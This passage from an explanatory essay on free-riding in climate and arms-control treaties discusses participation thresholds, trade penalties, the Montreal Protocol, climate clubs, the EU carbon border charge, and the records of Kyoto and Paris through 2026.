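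These doubts matter because the moratorium depends on each nuclear power believing that the others are observing it. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, after more than thirty years without a test. Russia had promised in 2023 not to test as long as the United States refrained. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports a Russian diplomat's warning that Russia would respond in proportion to any new test. Russia, at least, resembles a country in the invasive-weed game, which does its part only while confident that the other will. An accusation nobody can check reduces that confidence even if it is false. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites in the meantime. These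 checks would provide some reassurance without requiring nine ratifications, but the states under suspicion would have to consent.

### Counting emissions as well as states

The Kyoto Protocol set two thresholds for entry into force, but didn't require any particular state to ratify. At least 55 states had to ratify, and the industrial countries among them had to account for at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This meant that neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could bring the treaty into force by themselves.

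Under the second rule, any group of countries with more than 45% of the emissions could block the treaty. No single country had that much, though the United States came closest with about 36%. When it refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining industrial countries had about 64%, so any one of them with more than 9% could now block the treaty alone. Russia, with 17%, gained a veto it had not had while the United States was expected to join. Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short of having one.

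Russia used this position. At talks in Marrakesh in late 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 18 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its move towards ratifying Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. The forest credits show that holding out can weaken a treaty, since they allowed Russia to emit more or sell more of its emission allowances.

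The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the Kyoto Protocol's thresholds of 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but measured the 55% against the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. This made it harder for a few large emitters to block the treaty. China had about 20% of the total and the United States about 18%, so the other countries could have brought the agreement into force even if both had refused. It took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, partly because of the broader base and partly because each country could choose its own target, which made ratifying much less demanding.

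### How negotiators choose the threshold

Countries that expect to stay outside a treaty may still want it to have a high participation threshold. In the ten-country example, an outsider gets 15.5 if three countries cooperate voluntarily and 39.5 if a believable threshold keeps six cooperating. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) used this kind of reasoning to explain why all the countries in a negotiation, including some that don't intend to sign, often accept a minimum participation rule.

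The published version, *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), adds a stage to the usual model, in which countries choose the threshold before they decide whether to join. The threshold then holds together a partial coalition. The ten-country figures suggest why countries might not require everyone to join. A country certain to be a member would want a threshold of ten, which would give it 50, while one that expected to be the only outsider would want a threshold of nine, which would give it 81.5.

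*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested a similar idea in the laboratory by having players vote on a participation requirement before deciding whether to join. If players care only about their own payoffs, they should vote for the requirement that is best for the group, and a coalition of that size should form. The later version of the study, McEvoy's *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, reports that voting worked very well when the best outcome required every player to take part. When it required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions.

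This is like a country in the ten-country example choosing 9.5 for everyone over 22 for itself and 39.5 for the outsiders. The researchers suggest a sense of fairness may be the reason. If governments or their voters feel the same way, a threshold that openly allows free-riders may be harder to agree on than the theory predicts, even though it is less vulnerable to a single refusal.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), studied groups of four players who could volunteer for an institution that would commit its members to contributing everything they had to a public good. It went ahead only if every volunteer then agreed. Players who had not volunteered could contribute nothing and still share in the benefits. Some attempts to form an institution failed, but those that succeeded raised contributions and average earnings.

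A later experiment, *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated this game with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve that stayed together for 20 rounds. The researchers adjusted the payoffs so that an institution covering a given share of the group was equally profitable whatever the group's size. Institutions almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve. This makes it hard to treat success among four players as evidence about a treaty that needs 44 states, although governments, unlike the students, have diplomats and years to negotiate.

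Negotiators can also change what members must do instead of how many must join. In the previous section's example, a less demanding treaty attracted all ten countries. But in the laboratory experiments reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), few players joined a coalition that required members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole, and lowering the requirement attracted no more of them. Participation and contributions both rose when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all. Under this rule, no member has to contribute more than it proposed, but the least willing member sets the minimum for everyone. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), by the same researchers, reported that voluntary coalitions achieved less cooperation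 than groups in which every player had to take part.

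## Trade penalties and payments that make joining worthwhile

A minimum participation clause does little to keep countries in a treaty once it is in force. In the ten-country example, a member of the full coalition gets 50 by staying and 81.5 by leaving. The other nine can remove its incentive to leave by imposing a penalty of at least 31.5 if it does, by paying it at least 31.5 to stay, or by combining the two. Payments alone cannot hold a coalition of equal countries together, so most of the incentive to stay has to come from the penalty.

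### How large the penalty must be

The penalty has to match what a member gains by leaving, which is (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2 in a coalition of *k* countries. The same penalty is enough to attract the *k*-th member, because a country deciding whether to join *k* − 1 others compares the same two payoffs. The penalty needed is 1.5 for the fourth country, 12 for the seventh and 31.5 for the tenth.

Exclusion from trade can penalize an outsider more as the coalition grows. A country shut out of three of nine foreign markets can still sell to the other six, but a country shut out of all nine has no other market. Suppose an outsider loses nothing from exclusion while the coalition has five members or fewer, then loses 10 for each member beyond the fifth, and that members neither gain nor lose by excluding it.

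| Countries already in | Gain from staying out | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 8 | 24 | 30 |
| 9 | 31.5 | 40 |

A coalition of three stays at three, because a fourth country would lose 1.5 by joining and faces no penalty for refusing. Seven is a tipping point, where any member would gain by leaving and any outsider would gain by joining. A coalition of four to six shrinks to three, while a coalition of eight or nine grows until all ten countries have joined and there is no one left to punish.

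A participation clause can get the group past that point. If the treaty and its trade ban take effect only when eight countries have joined, a country that holds out can expect to be excluded rather than to free-ride.

Trade helps less when countries that stay out do not risk losing it. Eichner and Pethig (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, added markets for fuel and consumer goods to the standard treaty model. In that model, stable coalitions could be much larger, but world emissions were only slightly lower than with no agreement, however many countries signed.

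### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with trade penalties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in January 1989.

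From 1990, parties could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Another ban covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but decided this was impractical. A country outside the treaty was exempt from the bans if it could show that it was meeting the treaty's limits, so the bans penalized free-riding rather than failure to sign.

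Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply. This was not enough for China and India, which expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators and did not want to pay for costlier substitutes. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. The rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

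Substitutes were also cheaper than many expected. Some electronics manufacturers saved money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs. Low costs greatly reduce the gain from leaving a treaty that fixes the size of the cut, as a phase-out does. Suppose each of the ten countries must cut 10 units, and the others still do so if one leaves. At the original cost, a country gains 40.5 by leaving. If cuts become four times cheaper, it gains only 4.5, because it would choose to cut 4 units on its own and would save little by avoiding the rest. If they become ten times cheaper, it would cut all 10 units anyway, so no penalty is needed.

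Scholars disagree about which of these features produced the near-universal membership. Barrett gives the trade measures a central role because they discouraged countries from staying out and kept production from moving to those that did. The parties rarely had to apply the bans, as one would expect if the threat worked. Others point to the protocol's low costs and large domestic benefits. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone.

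The American figures explain only why a rich country joined. China and India were still outside the agreement when the import ban began, and they joined only after they were promised money. Both had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries, so being shut out of trade threatened them less than it threatened a small country that imported its refrigerants. The bans, the fund and the extra time all came within a few years of each other, so their separate effects can't be measured. But the record suggests that trade penalties worked best on small countries, and that the largest holdouts also had to be paid.

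Payments can also set off bargaining over how to divide them. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) gives an example in which three countries share a surplus of 300 and any two can decide the split. They might start with 100 each, but two could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could respond by offering one of them 115 and taking 115 itself, and so on without end. The Multilateral Fund limited such bargaining by paying only for documented extra costs, although China and India still gained by holding out.

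### A club with a tariff wall

Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, through a tax or a market in emission permits. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused much pollution.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, all the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of this change ($36.7 billion) comes from what it would gain by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders, and the rest ($15.6 billion) from avoiding the club's tariffs. The gain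 from taxing outsiders disappears as the club fills up, because fewer of them are left to tax.

He ran the model with four carbon prices and with tariffs from zero to 10%.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| any | 0% | none |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | all |
| $50 | 2% | about 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4, with changing membership |
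| $100 | 10% | still not all |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the carbon price. If every region took part, emissions would fall by 18% at $25 and by 72% at $100. Because both the cuts and the price are four times as large, membership costs roughly sixteen times as much, while the tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. Regions that burn a lot of carbon for each dollar of output are the most reluctant to join. Across all the combinations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83% of cases, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%.

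These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) dropped that assumption. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. A few founders commit first, and the rest then decide whether to join. Members and outsiders impose on each other whatever border taxes serve them best. These taxes are typically around 17%, much heavier than the penalties Nordhaus considered. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

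| Founders | Highest price per tonne | Fall in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

For comparison, the best price for the world would be $156, which would cut emissions by 41%. The club survives retaliation because each outsider loses access to many markets, while the members lose access to few. But the founders need enough buying power to make the first outsiders join. When the EU and the United States start the club at $53, close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join first. Their membership makes exclusion more costly for others, and countries keep joining, with Australia and India last. This is the same process as in the ten-country table, with a founding group large enough to start beyond the tipping point.

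In both models, a carbon price of about $50 is close to the limit unless China helps to found the club. The result with all three founders also depends on the US government being willing to go first, and the United States has no national carbon price. Even then, countries such as India and Indonesia would be nearly indifferent between joining and staying out, so a small error in their estimated costs could mean that not every country joins.

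### Retaliation, trade law and the cost of punishing

Punishing a free-rider usually hurts the countries that do it, as dissolving the treaty would in the ten-country example. According to Nordhaus, however, a large importer can gain from a small tariff. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, and the importer's government collects the revenue. Members would therefore want to carry out the threat, but only if their markets are large and the tariffs moderate. A small country cannot push down world prices, so its own consumers would pay nearly the whole tariff. Retaliation could also turn a large importer's gain into a loss.

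Governments have retaliated against climate measures before. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for emissions on all flights to and from Europe, including the parts of the journey outside European airspace. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the United States passed a law allowing its government to do the same. The EU suspended the charge on intercontinental flights before the end of the year.

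Nordhaus's tariff would also break current trade law, under which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat one another equally. He therefore proposed amending the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. But an amendment to the equal-treatment rule takes effect only if every WTO member accepts it, so the club would need the consent of the countries it meant to penalize, unless its members were prepared to break the rule. Nordhaus warned that the danger to open trade was serious, and offered the club as a way to understand free-riding rather than as a specific treaty proposal.

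### The EU's border charge

The EU has adopted a narrower measure, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), which came fully into force in January 2026. It applies to iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* says it is meant to make foreign producers face similar carbon costs to their EU competitors. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the charge was meant to replace the free emission permits the EU had given its heavy industry to protect it.

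An importer needs one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide released in making its goods. For imports in the third quarter of 2026, a certificate cost €82.32, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*. An importer would therefore owe €164.64 on a tonne of steel whose production released two tonnes of carbon dioxide, less an adjustment for the free permits that EU steelmakers still receive. If the foreign mill had already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the charge would fall to €124.64, before the same adjustment. Importers cannot buy certificates until February 2027, so none had paid by the end of 2026.

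A border charge of this kind offsets a difference in costs, while Nordhaus's tariff punishes a country for staying out. Suppose a country sells the EU €50 billion of goods a year, including three million tonnes of steel whose production emitted six million tonnes of CO2. At €80 a tonne of CO2, the border charge would be €480 million, and it would shrink if the steelmakers cut their emissions. A uniform 5% tariff would be €2.5 billion and would not shrink until the country joined the club. The border charge also has no effect on a coal-fired power station that sells all its electricity at home, although its emissions do just as much damage to the climate.

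The charge does give governments some reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that importers can deduct a foreign carbon price only if it also applies to goods sold in the producer's home market, so a tax on exports alone wouldn't qualify. The EU recognises schemes in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it also had domestic reasons. Britain announced plans in 2023 for its own border charge, to begin in 2027.

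Russia has taken the EU to the WTO instead. Its economy ministry says the carbon border charge discriminates against imports and the EU's free permits are an illegal subsidy, according to TASS's *Russia appeals to WTO to resolve dispute over EU carbon regulations*. On 25 September 2026, the WTO set up a panel to hear the case. Thailand and 17 other countries and territories reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). Swissinfo's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia* notes that the case could stall because the United States has blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to function since 2019.

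The EU is closing gaps in the charge. Importers can avoid paying it on steel by buying simple products made from steel, and foreign companies can send their cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without reducing their total emissions. On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed that from 2028 the charge would also cover 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*, this would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The agreement also allows temporary exemptions if prices in the EU keep rising, which could weaken the charge when it costs European buyers most.

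### How much leakage there is to offset

Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 modelling studies found typical estimates of leakage between 5% and 25% of the emissions cuts that cause it, with an average of 14%. The average fell to 6% with a border charge. Studies of actual trade have found less. Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence in 2019 of leakage from European manufacturing under the EU's carbon market. But heavy industry was receiving most of its permits free at the time, so leakage may grow as the EU withdraws them.

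In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results, if every country set the carbon tax that best served its own interests, EU emissions would fall by 21.2%, but Russia's would rise by 3.5% and Saudi Arabia's by 4.8%. Weighted by countries' shares of world emissions, the increases would cancel about a tenth of the cuts, which is close to the modelling average.

If those countries also imposed the border taxes that suited them best, world emissions would fall by only another 1.3%. This is 3.4% of the further cut that the best worldwide carbon price would achieve. Much of the world's carbon dioxide comes from activities that involve little trade, such as transport. Border taxes also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which lowers fuel prices for countries that do not tax carbon. In the model, Russia's emissions then rise by 7.1% instead of 3.5%, and Saudi Arabia's by 11.5% instead of 4.8%.

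## What Kyoto and Paris show about free-riding

The Kyoto Protocol set fixed emissions limits for a minority of countries, while the Paris Agreement lets nearly every country choose its own target. Their results test the theory's prediction that a treaty without strong penalties can rarely be both broad and demanding.

### Kyoto: fixed limits for industrial countries

Kyoto set emissions limits for 38 industrial countries and for the European Community as a bloc. Together, the limits amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The European Community had to cut by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Canada and Japan by 6%, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at or below their 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

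The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate for approval. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level when it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign permits, and that the treaty could not work without the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect 16 days before the end of 2012, so Canada never had to account for its excess emissions.

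Canada might also have faced little penalty if it had stayed in and exceeded its limit. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell permits in the meantime. A country 100 million tonnes over would owe 130 million. But the penalty depended on the offender's cooperation, because each country negotiated its own limit for the next period and could hold out for a looser one or refuse to accept one at all.

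Even so, every country that stayed in complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, checked the final accounts of the 36 remaining countries. Nine of them, including Japan and Spain, emitted more than their limits and covered the difference with permits or credits from abroad. The group as a whole emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than its combined limit. But about 2.2 billion of this was "hot air", the spare allowances of former communist countries whose industries had collapsed in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

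Economists have to estimate what the treaty's members would have emitted without it to isolate its effect. *Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?* (Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2016) and *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (Maamoun, 2019) both estimate that the treaty reduced members' emissions by about 7%. Almer and Winkler (2017) compared each of the larger emitters with a weighted mix of countries that had no limits, and found little evidence of any reduction.

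Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, also found that emissions within the committed countries fell by about 7%, but that their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall. This suggests that leakage cancelled the gain. Countries that accept limits may differ from others in other ways, so the study used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept them. But most EU countries belong to the court, and the EU had climate policies of its own, so the method may not fully separate Kyoto's effect from the effect of those policies. The data also end in 2007, before the limits applied.

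Even the favourable estimates imply a small effect on global emissions. The countries with limits produced roughly a quarter of the global total by the end of the period, so a 7% cut in their emissions amounted to less than 2% of that total. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand then refused further limits under Kyoto for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan had said in 2010 that it saw no point in extending a treaty that covered only about a quarter of world emissions. The amendment setting the new limits took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

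### Paris: a target for almost everyone

The Paris Agreement dropped fixed limits. Each party must submit a climate plan with its own target every five years and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. A committee reviews compliance but cannot punish anyone. On these terms 195 parties joined, including China, India and, for a time, the United States.

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with these goals every year. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that the world will pass 1.5°C, and that in the best case still available, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require world emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but current pledges would cut them by only 11–15%. Even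 staying below 2°C would take a cut of 24%, by UNEP's figures.

Governments are also falling short of their own pledges. If they carried out the pledges in full and kept up similar efforts afterwards, warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put the figures at 2.3–2.5°C for pledges and 2.8°C for policies. The gap has narrowed mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

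Only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. A country can meet its target without cutting emissions. India's main target, for example, limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, and UNEP projects that its total emissions will rise.

World emissions have grown by about 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to Paris. Solar power capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, largely because panels became cheap. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Kyoto, because nearly every country joined Paris.

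### After the United States left

The United States joined Paris in 2016 under President Obama. President Trump announced in 2017 that it would leave, and the withdrawal took effect in November 2020. The country rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. Trump started a second withdrawal when he returned to office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

That month Trump also announced that the United States would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiated Kyoto and Paris. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) notes that only parties to the convention can join Paris, so a future president who wanted to return to the Paris Agreement would have to rejoin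 the convention first. Sengupta reports in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* that experts disagree about whether rejoining would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 UN climate conference, said on 12 November 2026 that none had left since the American exit or asked to leave the UN climate convention (Folha de Pernambuco, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*, 2026). No country followed in 2017 either, and Nicaragua and Syria joined within months of Trump's first announcement. Turkey may have been a partial exception, because President Erdoğan said that year that the American decision made Turkish ratification less likely, though he was also demanding access to climate funds. Turkey ratified in 2021, after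 the United States had returned.

Most governments also filed new pledges knowing that the United States was leaving. Apart from the United States, only Saudi Arabia and Argentina among G20 members lack a 2035 target. Ámbito's *COP31 de Turquía* describes President Milei's government in Argentina as an early critic of the Paris Agreement. In June 2026, at a meeting China hosted with the EU and Canada, China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that countries staying out would not slow the process, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. A private donor, Michael Bloomberg, covered the American share of the convention's budget, normally about 20%.

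Other countries have carried on without the United States, but that doesn't mean they are making up for its absence. Mexico is the only G20 member whose latest plan strengthened its 2030 target. UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The climate scientist Johan Rockström thinks the true effect is larger, because other countries ease off when the largest historical polluter does little. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what those countries would have pledged if the United States had stayed.

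Emissions data for 2025 show no general retreat from climate action. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports UNEP's preliminary finding that emissions fell in India, Russia and the EU, and rose in China, Indonesia and the United States. The American increase was by far the largest, at 133 million tonnes, about 0.2% of the world total. But one year's emissions depend heavily on weather and economic growth, and most policies take longer than a year to have any effect.

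COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, was the first UN climate conference after the withdrawal took effect. It ended two days late without an overall agreement. The proposed text acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, and the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

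Accounts differ on who was to blame. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels before the EU raised new objections over trade. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network that campaigns for developing countries, blames the EU's threat to walk out.

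The agreement seems intact despite the failure in Antalya. Governments still adopted decisions on 36 agenda items, including rules for carbon markets and climate finance, and no party threatened to leave the treaty. But they couldn't agree on how much to demand of one another. The conference decides by consensus, so any determined party can block a stronger text, and a broad membership includes more parties with a reason to do so.

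### Depth against membership

The Paris Agreement may have survived the US withdrawal partly because it requires little of its members. Suppose a treaty requires each of the ten countries in the main example to cut a fixed amount, and the other nine still comply if one leaves. Without a treaty, each country cuts one unit and gets 9.5.

| Each member must cut | Each member's gain over no treaty | What one country gains by leaving |
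|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 28 | 8 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Raising the requirement from 5 units to 10 increases each member's gain from the treaty by less than half, but makes the temptation to leave five times as large. If leaving does damage worth 2 to a country's reputation, members will stay in a treaty that requires 3 units each, but not in one that requires 5.

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made a similar argument about treaties in general. They argued that states may comply because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states usually comply without being punished and concluded that penalties mattered little. Downs and his colleagues defined a treaty's depth as the difference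 between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. Deeper treaties give members more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

All 36 countries still bound by Kyoto's limits complied, but the limits required nothing of Russia and Ukraine, and Canada, for which compliance would have been expensive, had left. It is hard to test more widely whether compliance is high because treaties are shallow, since a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it. A high compliance rate could mean that a treaty is shallow, or that it is deep and works well.

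Researchers disagree about whether a more demanding treaty must have fewer members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this trade-off arises when a treaty sets the same standard for every member. If standards can differ, a reluctant country can join without lowering the standard for others. Paris allows this, but its members choose their own targets, so a country that could meet a demanding target can choose an easy one.

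Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce membership, and offers of financial or technical help increased it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants stricter treaties, but enforcement clauses may be as weak as Kyoto's, and a country has no reason to stay out because of a penalty it can easily avoid.

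A treaty could also start with the most willing countries and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that this can lead to deeper cooperation than starting with everyone, because reluctant states have no say in the original terms. This approach resembles the climate clubs in the previous section, though latecomers still need a reason to join.

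*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) brought together 224 studies to test whether treaties change behaviour. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that appeared to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

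That finding gives Downs and his colleagues some support, but the treaties with enforcement may have had more committed members to begin with, because states choose which treaties to join and which to equip with penalties. Trade agreements are also easier to enforce than a climate treaty, because a country can restrict access to its market when a partner breaks the rules. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions, banning trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

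### Free-riding or domestic politics?

Free-riding may not be the main obstacle to climate policy. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that policy depends more on conflict within each country between those it would hurt, such as coal companies and their workers, and those it would benefit. They reason that if fear of free-riders were the main obstacle, governments would make their own efforts depend on what others did, but they find little evidence of this. For example, the other industrial countries went ahead with Kyoto after the United States refused, and many governments adopted climate policies without waiting for a global agreement.

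Opinion research supports the same conclusion. In *Commitment Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer ran survey experiments in the United States and China. Telling people that other countries were failing to keep their commitments did little to reduce support for the agreement.

The American withdrawals also fit a domestic explanation better than a free-riding one. The United States had as much to gain from free-riding the day after Biden took office as the day before, but the party in power and the interests it represented had changed.

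Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, reply that this evidence doesn't rule out free-riding, because a free-rider doesn't have to respond to what others do. In the ten-country example, an outsider cuts one unit however much the others cut. If every country behaved like this, a large country could leave an agreement without changing anyone else's policy, and they would all still be cutting far too little. If extra cuts were worth less the more others cut, free-riders would even cut slightly more when a country left.

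Other countries stayed in the Paris Agreement after the United States left, which is evidence against the idea that they cooperate only while it does. It doesn't show whether they are free-riding. Some governments have made their efforts depend on what others do. In 2007 the EU offered to raise its 2020 target from a 20% cut in emissions to 30% if other rich countries made comparable commitments. It judged that they had not, and kept the target at 20%. When Canada and Japan abandoned Kyoto's limits, both pointed to countries that weren't bound by them, though a government that wants to leave for domestic reasons has an incentive to blame other countries.

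Other observations would do more to separate the two explanations.

| What happens | If free-riding matters most | If domestic conflict matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A new party takes power, and nothing changes abroad | Policy changes little | Policy may change a lot |
| Other countries start to reward cuts or penalize their absence | Policy becomes stricter | Policy changes only if this strengthens one side at home |
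| Countries differ in size but have similar industries and politics | Larger countries do more for their size, because they keep more of the benefit | Size makes little difference |

The American record supports the domestic explanation on the first test, and Britain's supports it on the third. Britain produces less than 1% of the world's emissions and would keep very little of the benefit of cutting its own, yet it has pledged to cut them to 81% below the 1990 level by 2035. However, cheap wind power and the hope of influencing other countries also give it reasons to act. The second test is the most useful because it bears directly on whether penalties would work. The EU's border charge may eventually provide evidence on this, but importers have not yet had to pay it.

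The two explanations can both be true. Domestic conflict determines whose interests a government serves, while free-riding is about whether it counts the harm its emissions do to people abroad. For example, the Obama administration estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly $50 of damage worldwide. The first Trump administration counted mainly the damage within the United States, and its estimates ranged from $1 to $7. A free-riding government would use the lower figures, but the United States adopted them only after an election changed the administration.

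## When a known danger threshold makes restraint easier

Countries in the ten-country example gain from free-riding partly because damage builds up gradually, so a country that cuts emissions less makes the climate only slightly worse for itself. That incentive changes if damage jumps at a certain point, as it might if an ice sheet collapsed. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) argued that if countries know where that point lies and fear it enough, a treaty can include all of them and still be demanding, without trade penalties or payments.

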